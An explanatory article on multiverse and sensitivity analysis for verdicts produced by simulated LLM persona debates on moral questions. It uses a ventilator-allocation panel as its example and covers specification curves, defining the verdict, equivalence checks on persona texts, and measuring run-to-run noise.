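# Multiverse and sensitivity analysis of verdicts from simulated moral debates

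## Simulated moral debates and the origins of multiverse analysis

A simulated moral debate is an exchange in which language models, each playing an assigned role, argue over a moral question and produce a verdict. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can be instructed to write as a nurse, a lawyer or a follower of Kant. Researchers can put several of these roles on a panel, have them speak in turn and count their votes. The verdict may depend on the arguments, but it may also depend on things nobody meant to matter, such as which role spoke first, how the roles were worded or chance variation between runs.

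Sensitivity analysis means varying something about a study to see how much the result changes. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis, a thorough form of it, for their own data. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs the study under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results.

### How a debate runs

ADEPT, a system that Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, makes a good example because it is simple and Zohny published everything that went into it. The scenario concerns an English hospital system that expects 58 patients in need of a ventilator within 72 hours and has 32 machines. A panel must recommend one of four rules:

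1. Give ventilators to the patients with the best short-term survival score, reassess every 48 hours, and move a machine to someone else if its user gets worse.
2. Rank patients by the same score and, if patients tie for the last machine, hold a lottery with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
3. Allocate once by the score, and never withdraw a machine in order to give it to another patient.
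4. Proceed as in Option 1, but add a point for health and other essential workers.

The panel consists of six personas. A persona is the written role that a model plays, and in ADEPT it is a short file containing a name, a guiding principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding, a style of argument and some forbidden moves. The debate has opening statements, rebuttals and a secret ballot. At each turn, a controlling program assembles a prompt from the persona file, the scenario, the four options and the dialogue so far, and sends it to OpenAI's o3 model. In the ballot, each persona names an option and gives reasons. The program extracts and counts the six votes, and the option with the most votes is the verdict. A neutral "summariser" then writes a one-page account.

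Zohny ran o3 at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its words, and at this setting the same prompt can produce a different speech on a second try, and so possibly a different vote. The same model also wrote all six parts. The personas differ only in their instructions, so they all share any leaning that o3 has.

Zohny held two debates on the same scenario. Four personas took part in both. In the second, a deontologist (who judges by duties) and a legal arbiter replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist (who judges by relationships and responsibility for the vulnerable).

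| Persona | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Consequentialist (judges by outcomes) | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Virtue ethicist (judges by character) | Option 2 | Option 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Option 2 | not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Option 2 | not on the panel |
| Deontologist | not on the panel | Option 3 |
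| Legal arbiter | not on the panel | Option 2 |
| **Tally** | **4–2 for Option 2** | **4–2 for Option 2** |

Option 2 won 4–2 in both debates, but only the disability-rights advocate voted for it both times. Zohny writes in the abstract that the new panel changed the final positions of four continuing personas, but the published ballots show changes for only three: the nurse, the consequentialist and the virtue ethicist.

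The transcripts contain reasons for each switch. In the first debate, the consequentialist estimated that Option 1 would save six to nine more people than a rule without reallocation. In the second, it estimated the harm from lost public trust, lawsuits and staff leaving, and concluded that Option 2 was better. The nurse, who had wanted the flexibility to move machines, now stressed the bond with a patient already on one. Zohny thinks both were probably swayed by the legal arbiter's claim that no English authority supports withdrawal for reallocation. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog post about the project, Zohny concludes that "who's in the (virtual) room changes everything".

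That is a plausible reading of the transcripts, but one run per panel cannot show whether the nurse was persuaded or would have voted differently on a rerun anyway. Zohny acknowledges that two debates are too few to judge consistency, and that Option 2 may have won both because o3 leans towards solutions that look fair and uncontroversial. Zohny also notes that the consequentialist did not explain how it got its new figures.

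Supporters of Option 2 in both debates praised it for not taking machines away from patients, but its text does not address withdrawal. Options 1 and 4 allow withdrawal, and Option 3 forbids it. The personas seem to have assumed that Option 2 forbids it too, and adding one sentence about withdrawal to the option might have changed several votes.

### Choices that the reader never sees

Someone could therefore dispute ADEPT's verdict by questioning its setup, meaning the complete combination of choices behind a debate, rather than its arguments. They could ask why Zohny chose o3, 0.7, six seats and a plain count of first choices. Zohny disclosed all of these choices, but readers cannot tell what verdict another, equally sensible setup would have given.

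Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. To test a hypothesis, they first have to turn raw answers into a data set, deciding, for example, which participants to drop or where to split a scale in two. Each decision usually has several defensible options, and Short and colleagues (2026) note in a guide to multiverse analysis that researchers rarely have a strong theoretical reason for the one they choose. The published result comes from one combination of these choices.

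Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed analysing the same data in every reasonable way. Their example was a pair of studies by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013) on whether women's religious and political attitudes vary with fertility over the menstrual cycle. In both studies, with 275 and 502 participants, single women reported less religiosity at high fertility and women in relationships reported more. This pattern was statistically significant in both, which by convention means that one at least as strong would appear less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect.

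Steegen and colleagues went back to the raw answers and listed five points at which the original team could reasonably have done something else:

- which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility (five versions, all from papers by Durante and collaborators);
- how to estimate when the next period starts (two ways in the first study, three in the second);
- whether a woman who ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single, as committed, or drops out (three);
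- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three);
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two).

These choices produce 180 combinations for the first study and 270 for the second. Some are inconsistent, such as those that exclude women based on one measure of cycle length but estimate fertility from another. Steegen and colleagues removed these and ran the original test on each of the remaining data sets, 120 for the first study and 210 for the second.

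The religiosity effect was significant in 7 of the 120 versions of the first study, barely above the 5% expected by chance, and in 88 of the 210 versions (42%) of the second. For the political outcomes, which only the second study measured, the share of versions with a significant effect ranged from 8% for fiscal attitudes, where Durante's team had also found no effect, to 57% for campaign donations.

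The full grid of results also showed which choices the findings depended on. For social attitudes, the effect appeared when the ambiguous "dating" group counted as single and disappeared when it counted as committed. A clearer question about relationship status would remove this ambiguity and shrink the two multiverses to 40 and 70 data sets. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the data, does not solve the problem because it specifies one analysis and leaves the results of the others unknown. Steegen and colleagues deliberately set no threshold above which a finding counts as robust.

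### The specification curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a method closely related to multiverse analysis in the working paper *Specification Curve* (2015), and published the journal version as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). A specification is one complete combination of analytical choices. The procedure has three steps.

1. List every specification that fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not merely duplicate another on the list.
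2. Run them all and plot the results in order of size, with marks under each point to show the choices behind it. This chart is the specification curve.
3. Test the whole curve at once, by asking how often data with no real effect in them would produce a curve as striking.

The third step goes beyond what Steegen and colleagues did, and the hurricane example shows why it is useful. Jung and colleagues (2014) had reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously. Simonsohn and colleagues tested this claim with 1,728 specifications, varying which storms to include, how to measure the femininity of a name, what else to control for, the type of regression, and the form of the predicted effect. According to the working paper, 37 of these specifications, about 2%, gave a significant result.

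Yet 1,704 of the 1,728 specifications pointed in the predicted direction. To test whether chance could produce such results, the researchers shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which removed any true link, and ran all the specifications on each shuffled set. In 425 of the 500 sets, at least 37 specifications were significant. The agreement on direction was not unusual either (p = 0.156), because the specifications all use the same ninety-odd storms and tend to err together. Simulated debates carry the same risk. A hundred setups that run on the same base model, the language model that generates the personas' speech, could agree because of that model's leaning rather than anything a persona argued.

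The second example is a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with invented CVs under distinctively Black names or other names. Three samples (men, women, both), fifteen measures of CV quality and two regression models gave 90 specifications. Black names received significantly fewer callbacks in 85 of the 90 (94%). Two of the three tests of this finding's specification curve leave little room for doubt, but the third, based on direction alone, gave p = 0.125. The other finding, that a better CV helped Black applicants less, was significant in 13 of the 90 (14%), and only one of the three tests of its curve reached the usual significance threshold. Simonsohn and colleagues judged the first finding robust, the second weak and the hurricane effect not robust at all.

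Neither method removes judgement, because somebody still has to list the reasonable specifications, and experts will list different ones. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this. They want to reduce the influence of arbitrary decisions while preserving that of principled ones. That distinction is harder to draw for moral debates, since the choice of who sits on a panel can itself be a moral position.

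### From analysing data to generating it

The multiverse analysis of Steegen and colleagues starts from the answers of 777 women. When a language model produces the answers, researchers also make choices before the data exist, and those choices change the raw data. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter for "silicon samples", in which models stand in for human survey respondents.

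Cummins had models simulate the answers of 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on the belief that the world is just and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins varied the model (nine in total), its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the prompt, and whether the questions came all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one by one, for a total of 252 configurations. Cummins then compared the simulated answers with the human data to see whether they ranked the people correctly, matched the spread of their scores, and recovered the correlation between the two questionnaires.

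That correlation was 0.26 in the human data and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the configurations. The most accurate configuration, which used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Random draws are unlikely to explain the whole spread, since the configurations at temperature zero, where a model's output varies least, covered the same range.

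Configurations that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another, and those that ranked people better on the just-world questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation. Cummins concludes that no single set of choices suits every purpose, which is a little weaker than saying that no configuration did well on every criterion.

The human benchmark is itself imprecise because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them in half at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, almost as much as the simulations' typical error of 0.26. A second study, which re-examined a much-cited silicon sample by Argyle and colleagues (2023), has less of this problem because it used 500 respondents. Of its 66 configurations, 53 gave usable output, and their agreement with the human pattern of associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with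 0.72 in the original. A researcher who ran only one configuration could therefore have found either weak or strong agreement.

Cummins warns against assuming that these results carry over to simulations in which models interact. There is now some early evidence from such simulations. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Changing a persona's layout but not its content moved the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points in one model and by about 1 point in another.

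Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, ran what they call a multiverse analysis of a multi-agent simulation, a game in which 24 agents have to settle on a shared name. Most changes to the setup shifted the outcome no more than noise would. But when the prompt addressed the model as a player instead of an outside observer, the share of runs ending on one particular name rose from 0.35 to 1.00. The original study had specified the observer wording, but a reader could easily miss it. Downes and colleagues ran each version only 20 times, so they could have missed smaller effects, and they changed one choice at a time, so they could not see how changes interact.

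### What researchers have tried on moral debates

Moral debates have so far had partial treatment, with each study varying one or two of the choices.

- In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), pairs of personas that disagree about a dilemma argue for up to five turns and re-rate their position after each. The personas' political ideology and personality predicted their judgements best.
- *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares models judging alone with copies of the same model deliberating as a group, and the groups gave more utilitarian judgements, that is, ones more willing to accept a harm for a better total outcome.
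- Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, paired models from different companies and counted how often each abandoned its first verdict. In one pairing Gemini did so in 41.2% of dilemmas and its opponent in 0.6%.

Any of these choices can change a moral verdict or how the debate reaches it. Their combined effect is less clear. A non-exhaustive search found no study that crosses persona wording, seats, speaking order, base model and voting rule within one moral debate, though one may exist. ADEPT varied the occupants of two seats and ran each panel once.

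## Defining the verdict and sorting the setup choices

Before running a study that varies these choices together, the researcher has to decide what will count as the same verdict and which choices ought to leave it unchanged. A verdict is unreliable if it changes with the seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws, but adding a Kantian to the panel may change it for a good reason.

### What counts as the same verdict

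Whether ADEPT's two ventilator debates reached the same verdict depends on the definition.

| Definition of the verdict | First debate | Second debate | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning option | Option 2 | Option 2 | Yes |
| Margin over the runner-up | 4–2 over Option 1 | 4–2 over Option 3 | Same size, different rival |
| Options in order of votes | 2, then 1, then 3 and 4 tied | 2, then 3, then 1 and 4 tied | No |
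| "No withdrawal of a ventilator for reallocation" | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Yes, and more strongly |

A hospital board that must adopt a protocol needs a verdict that names the exact option. The coarser claim is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the panel opposes taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. By that definition, the second panel was unanimous and the first was split.

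The coarser claim, however, depends on how Option 2 is read, and its wording is ambiguous. The table follows Zohny and the personas in reading it as a ban on withdrawal. A strict reader would count only the votes for Option 3, which were 0 of 6 in the first debate and 2 of 6 in the second, so the claim would fail in both. It is safer to count the votes against the rules that expressly allow withdrawal, which gives 4 of 6 and then 6 of 6 and requires no assumption about Option 2.

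The margin is worth recording even when only the winner matters, because one changed vote would turn a 4–2 result into a tie. A researcher who may want to compare full rankings has to ask for them on the ballot. ADEPT asked each persona for a single option, so the order in the table reflects only the vote counts.

Verdicts with fewer categories change less often, partly because merging categories can hide a change but never create one. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information. Rewriting the stories changed 12.4% of verdicts, but 42% of those changes didn't alter whether the narrator was blamed.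 Counting only the changes that did would cut the rate to about 7%. The reduction varies by model, since 72% of GPT-4.1's changes left the narrator's blame unaltered, compared with only 22% of Qwen 2.5's.

Researchers have to define the verdict before they see the results. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asks them to write down in advance which property of the result must hold and how much deviation they will tolerate. Without that rule, they can easily find something stable. For example, nobody voted for Option 4 in either ADEPT debate, so a researcher choosing the definition afterwards could report that the verdict "reject Option 4" was unanimous both times. Coarser definitions also raise the rate of chance agreement. Two random picks from four options match a quarter of the time, while two random answers to a yes-or-no question match half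 the time.

### Fixed menus and free-form conclusions

A fixed list of options makes verdicts easy to compare, but it limits what the panel can conclude. In ADEPT, the nurse proposed a "blended protocol" with a five-to-seven-day ventilator trial, and the disability-rights advocate wanted recalibrated scores and a lottery as the main method. Neither was on the ballot, so each became a vote for the nearest option.

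Extra options can change the outcome substantially. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added a compromise and a reframed option to 307 two-sided dilemmas. Human participants chose one of the additions about 60% of the time, whether people or GPT-5 had written them. Fifteen language models chose them 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason not to let a model write the options for a panel of models.

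Free-form conclusions avoid this problem, but somebody has to sort them into categories afterwards. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva dropped the instructions and the list of verdicts and showed the models only the story, 55% of verdicts differed from the originals, compared with about 23% when they only moved the instructions or asked for the explanation first. The share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the free-form answers gave no verdict. Sorting errors probably account for some of the 55%. Two people who sorted 100 of these answers, a sample weighted towards ambiguous ones, agreed on 66.1% with five categories and 88.7% with two.

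Researchers also disagree about how a fixed menu of options shifts answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites one study in which forced choices became closer to random once the researchers corrected for option order and labels, and another in which cultural effects were stronger without the menu.

For a moral debate, it is sensible to keep the menu of verdicts, let each persona add an amendment or answer "none of these", and report how often personas do either. If the conclusions are free-form, the researcher should write the categories before the runs, have two people code a sample without knowing which setup produced it, and use no finer categories than the coders can agree on. Changing the menu or the categories changes the question, so the result should be treated as a different study.

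### Why unlike choices should not share a multiverse

The definition of a multiverse leaves open how to tell which combinations are reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort the alternatives at each decision point into three types:

- **Equivalent.** The alternatives address the same question about equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. They belong in one multiverse.
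- **Non-equivalent.** Evidence or theory favours one alternative, or the alternatives answer different questions. The researcher drops the worse ones or analyses them separately.
- **Uncertain.** Nobody can say whether the alternatives are equivalent, or which is better. Each gets its own multiverse, which the researcher treats as exploration.

Alternatives can differ in how well they measure something, in which effect they estimate, or in how precisely they estimate it. All three differences also occur in simulated debates. A persona file that misstates Kant's views is a poor measure of what a Kantian would say. A panel that includes a lawyer is partly judging whether a rule is lawful, as well as whether it is right. On a panel of three, one erratic vote can decide the result.

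Mixing the types quickly becomes a problem because the combinations multiply. If a study has five two-way choices and one option is better in each, only 1 of the 32 combinations (3%) uses the better option every time. With five three-way choices, the share is 0.4%.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the effect on simulated data in which inflammation raises depression by a standardised 0.20. They first ran all 1,216 combinations of analysis choices they could think of. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the analyses were statistically significant. Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue, which in these data is caused by both inflammation and depression, because controlling for a shared result distorts the estimated relation between its causes.

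They then removed the inferior alternatives and treated the role of fatigue as uncertain, which left two multiverses of six analyses each. Without fatigue as a control, all six effects were significant and were between 0.14 and 0.16, slightly below the true value because the measures of inflammation were imperfect. With fatigue as a control, the effects were between −0.04 and 0.01. The large multiverse had obscured a stable effect by including analyses that should not have been run.

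The same thing can happen to a moral verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel weighted towards duties rejects reallocation in 98 of 100 runs, and a panel weighted towards outcomes rejects it in 4 of 100. When the runs are pooled, the verdict is "no reallocation" 51% of the time, which looks like a coin toss even though each panel is almost perfectly consistent.

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) splits the variation in results into variation within each set of causal assumptions and variation between sets. In a simulation built to illustrate the method, variation between sets made up a median of 99.6% of the total.

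Some researchers would object that a multiverse was never meant to yield one overall number. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to visualise multiverses, describes a dispute between those who use them to see the spread of the estimates and those who use them to learn about the specifications. The dispute intensified over a study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who ran 3.6 billion specifications and whose results suggested that political science findings are not robust. Mixing different kinds of setup choices does less harm to a reader who looks at each choice separately, but it still makes any single percentage misleading. This includes the survival rate, which is the share of all results that give the reference verdict.

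### Context-relevant and context-irrelevant changes

TRAILS, the taxonomy that Ye and colleagues propose for auditing simulations, adds a test for interpreting changes to the setup. A change is context-relevant if the thing varied has a meaningful counterpart in human life or social theory for the claim at hand. For a claim about echo chambers in a simulated social network, the number of like-minded contacts each user starts with is context-relevant, while whether the prompt describes a user in bullet points or in prose is context-irrelevant. If a context-relevant change alters the result, the claim holds only under certain conditions. If a context-irrelevant change alters it, the result depends on how the simulation was built.

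TRAILS also separates changes to a simulation's wording from changes to its design, but in Ye and colleagues' classification either kind can be relevant or irrelevant. They class the framing of a game in moral terms as relevant, though only the wording changes, presumably because framing sways human players too. They class the probability that a simulated user is active in a given round as irrelevant to their echo-chamber claim, though it is part of the design.

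In a moral debate, implementation choices correspond to context-irrelevant changes and should make no moral difference, while substantive choices correspond to context-relevant changes and may rightly change the verdict. Ye and colleagues ask researchers to record any doubt about how they classify a choice but have no category for doubtful cases, so the table below borrows the category "uncertain" from Del Giudice and Gangestad. Whether a choice is relevant depends on the claim, and the table assumes the claim is that these moral views, arguing with one another, arrive at this verdict.

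| Setup choice | Placement | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Implementation | It fixes only the random draws, and nobody could offer it as a reason for a verdict. |
| Temperature | Implementation, while speech stays coherent | It changes how varied the wording is and leaves the persona's instructions alone. Settings high enough to garble the speeches are inferior, so they stay out. |
| Persona wording | Implementation, if the texts pass an equivalence check | Two descriptions of one view should lead to the same verdict. A text that adds or drops a commitment describes another view. |
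| Speaking order | Implementation | An argument is no better for coming first. The exception is a procedure that deliberately gives someone, such as the affected patient, the last word. |
| Turn structure | Uncertain | A rebuttal round lets personas answer objections, which may rightly change votes. The choice between three rounds and four is usually arbitrary. |
| Seat allocation | Disputed; substantive by default | The mix of views on a panel is itself a moral position. |
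| Aggregation rule | Disputed; substantive by default | Rules differ in how much protection they give a minority. |
| Base model | Disputed; implementation, with separate results for each model | No one would defend a policy because a particular model wrote the speeches, but models have moral leanings of their own. |

Ye and colleagues list turn order twice, once as design and once as wording, which is a fair reflection of how slippery it is.

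### The disputed placements

**Seat allocation.** Zohny counts ADEPT's sensitivity to the composition of its panel as a measure of its success. On that view, a verdict that stayed the same whoever sat on the panel would be suspicious, since the personas' views might have had no influence. The argument for expecting the same verdict from different panels is that few designers have a principled reason for choosing six seats over eight, or a virtue ethicist over a contractualist (who judges by the rules people could reasonably agree to). If a report presents the verdict as that of "a balanced panel", any other balanced panel should reach it too.

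Each argument is right about a different kind of change. Doubling every seat, or replacing one consequentialist with another, keeps the balance of views, so it is an implementation choice. Replacing the care ethicist with a lawyer changes the balance, so the results for each balance should be kept separate.

**Aggregation rule.** Requiring unanimity before doctors may withdraw a ventilator protects the patient on it in a way that a simple majority does not, so choosing between these rules is a moral decision. Yet many designers count first choices only because that is the default. A reader told that "the panel supports Option 2" will assume that other ordinary rules would give the same result. In ADEPT most would, since Option 2 has a majority in both debates and exactly reaches a two-thirds threshold, though it fails unanimity. The choice of rule is classed as substantive by default because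 choosing between rules that give different verdicts often means deciding how much a minority should count.

TRAILS gives little help here because it leaves out measurement and evaluation. If the personas know the verdict rule before they speak, it can affect what they argue as well as how the program counts, so it then belongs to the design of the debate.

**Base model.** The base model is arguably a substantive choice, because changing it resembles replacing every member of the panel at once. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, pairs of models gave the same verdict on the same story only 63% to 77% of the time. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that larger and newer models commit firmly to one action where older ones such as Llama-2-7B-Chat wavered, and attributes this to stronger, more fixed moral priors. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*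 (2026) reports that switching on a model's extended reasoning systematically changes its moral judgements, so the choice of base model has to include that setting.

These findings show that models differ, but a difference between models is not a reason for a verdict when the claim is about moral views and arguments. The base model is therefore an implementation choice, at least among models capable of playing the roles. Each model's results still need to be reported separately, because a pooled figure would depend on how many models with each leaning the researcher happened to include.

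### Checking that two persona texts are equivalent

Persona wording counts as an implementation choice only if the different wordings describe the same view, which is easy to misjudge. Ye and colleagues give "Left" and "Democrat" as examples of persona wording. An American reader may take these as near-synonyms, but a French socialist is on the left and is not a Democrat. Three checks before the first debate catch most of these mistakes.

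ADEPT's persona files already contain most of what a list of preserved commitments needs. The deontologist's list would include the commitments that perfect duties override consequences and that one must not trade one person's rights for another's gain. A paraphrase has to keep every item at the same strength and add none. For example, "is reluctant to trade one person's rights for another's gain" fails because it turns a prohibition into a preference.

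The list also covers subtler shifts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Ye and colleagues, the prose persona seeks advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the bullet-point persona has "Stay strategic and competitive" as a separate instruction. This difference may not have contributed to the large swing in cooperation between the two versions, but a stricter rewrite would have ruled it out as a cause.

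At least two blind raters, who know the moral theory but not the purpose of the study or any votes, read the texts in pairs and say whether both describe the same view. Some pairs should be decoys that differ in one commitment, to catch a rater who answers "same" to everything. Zohny suggests having experts review whether personas are faithful to their theories. This is useful, but it doesn't establish that two texts describe the same view, because both can be faithful to consequentialism while one applies it to single acts and the other to general rules.

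In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit, two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories against five yes-or-no criteria. Both judged that every rewrite kept the core conflict, and 94% of the rewrites met all five criteria. Even so, retelling a story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, while trivial edits changed 7.5%, about the rate at which the models disagreed with themselves. The models may be fragile, or, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva also consider, the point of view may hint at the social situation, so that the retold story doesn't convey quite the same thing. Raters should therefore also say what they would infer about the persona from each text, which would expose such hints.

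In a comprehension test, the base model reads each version and answers questions about the persona's commitments, such as whether the persona may treat good consequences as a decisive reason. If the original text yields the expected answer 188 times out of 200 and a paraphrase 185 times (invented numbers), the model has understood both about equally well. A paraphrase that scores 150 is probably unclear.

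The comprehension test questions must cover what the persona believes, not the case under debate. Discarding every paraphrase that changed the vote on ventilators, for example, would guarantee a stable verdict. Del Giudice and Gangestad similarly judged one of their measures of inflammation by its relation to the other measures, never to depression, the outcome. If the model passes the comprehension test on two texts that blind raters call the same, and the votes still differ, that counts as fragility.

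A paraphrase that fails a check can still be useful as a separate persona. Putting it on the panel changes the seat allocation, so the results belong with those of the substantive choices.

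## Repeating the same debate to measure random variation

Suppose two versions of a nurse persona pass all three equivalence checks, and the panel's verdict still changes when one replaces the other. The wording may be responsible, or this panel's verdict may change now and then whatever anyone does. Only reruns of the unchanged debate can separate the two. If the original panel departs from its usual verdict in 6 of 30 reruns and the reworded panel also does so in 6 of 30, nothing suggests that the wording matters. If the original panel never departs, 6 in 30 is fairly good evidence that it does. (These numbers are invented.)

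The noise floor is how often the verdict changes when researchers rerun the same setup. They need to know it before they vary anything, because they can't interpret a flip rate without comparing it with the noise floor.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability, and the program draws one. The temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. For example, a hypothetical persona choosing between two options might have a 60% chance of voting for Option 2 at temperature 1. That chance rises to 64% at temperature 0.7 and 69% at 0.5. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, so the persona should vote for Option 2 every time.

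Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

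The cause is that computers round when they add decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The answer to one request therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

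These tiny differences matter most when the model's next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several processors, models and batch sizes and found a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant one on tokens between 0.2 and 0.8. A persona's vote falls in that range when the model gives two options similar probabilities.

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can remove this variation by fixing the seed and every hardware setting. The reruns will then match exactly, but the resulting noise floor of zero won't show what another seed would have produced, so repeats should use different seeds. Users have less control over a commercial model. OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the company provides a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to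 help users track such changes. Logging the fingerprint and alternating runs of the original and changed setups helps avoid mistaking an update to the provider's system for an effect of the change.

### How small differences grow over a debate

In a debate, each speech becomes part of the prompt for the next speaker, so changing one word early on can alter everything after it. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) measured this with committees of five agents that discussed policy questions for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent made an argument and stated how strongly it preferred each of three options. The researchers repeated each debate about 20 times and tracked how much the committee's average preferences differed between repeats.

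With GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0, reruns of the same debate diverged. In one health scenario, the distance between runs grew at a fitted rate of 0.022 per round for agents without roles and 0.054 for agents with roles. At those rates, the distance grows by factors of about 1.5 and 2.5, respectively, from round 3 to round 20.

Server noise may not be the only reason repeated debates differ, so Shimao and colleagues also ran a small Qwen model on hardware they controlled, where exact reruns were identical. They then gave it 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in wording or formatting. The debates still diverged over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. The decision usually varied less when the agents judged once, without hearing each other. Letting agents see only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where the team tried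 it.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, studied the same process token by token by disturbing the model's internal calculations at chosen points in a speech. Where the two likeliest tokens were nearly tied, the text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%). Where one token was a clear favourite, the text never changed in 2,560 trials. They then ran 15 of the altered debates to the end. The text stayed different in all 15, and the committee reached a different decision in three. They had picked these 15 because the text had already changed, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often debates end in a different decision.

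Some apparent noise comes from details that a program randomises unnoticed. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that conversations at temperature 0 still differed between runs, and attributes this to the new names and identifiers that agents received at the start of each run. Names, speaking order and the order of the options are setup choices, so they should stay fixed while the noise floor is being measured and can vary later.

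Voting has the opposite effect, because a majority can survive a few changed votes. Suppose, for illustration, that each persona has an independent 10% chance of abandoning its usual vote on a rerun. An option that normally wins 6–0 keeps its majority in 98% of reruns. An option that normally wins 4–2, as in both of Zohny's ventilator debates, keeps it in only 66%, assuming that neither dissenter switches to it. A shared transcript also makes the votes less independent, since one unusual speech can move several personas at once. Whether a panel is steadier than a single model therefore has to be measured in each case.

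### Measuring agreement between runs

In an invented example, 20 runs of the ventilator debate gave 14 verdicts for Option 2, four for Option 3, two for Option 1 and none for Option 4. Three measures describe these results. In them, R is the number of runs and n is the number of runs that gave a particular verdict.

**Departure from a reference verdict.** If the reference is Option 2, the rate is 1 − 14/20 = 30%.

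**Disagreement between pairs of runs.** This is the chance that two runs picked at random give different verdicts:

1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (R(R − 1)) = 1 − (14×13 + 4×3 + 2×1) / (20×19) = 48%

**Normalized entropy.** This measures how widely the verdicts spread over the K options available, where p is the share of runs that gave each verdict and an unused option counts as zero:

NE = −(1/log K) Σ p log p

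Here the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the sum is 0.80. Dividing by log 4 (1.39) gives NE = 0.58. NE is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the runs split evenly over all the options.

The 30% and the 48% describe the same runs, and either can serve as a noise floor as long as the flip rate after a change uses the same definition. Normalized entropy depends on the number of options. Adding a fifth option that nobody chose would lower it from 0.58 to 0.50 even if the panel behaved the same way. Publishing the raw counts is best because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

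### How many repeats a debate needs

If a run differs from the reference verdict with probability q, the chance that n runs all match it is (1 − q)ⁿ. When all n runs match, the one-sided 95% upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest q that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time.

| Runs, all matching the reference | Flip probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
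| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Even if all five runs match, the verdict could still flip almost half the time. The table's figures apply only if the researcher named the reference verdict before the repeats, for example because it was the published one. If the reference is whatever the five runs agreed on, the evidence is weaker. A fair coin lands the same way five times in a row in 6.25% of attempts, so five matching runs cannot rule out a coin toss at the usual 5% level.

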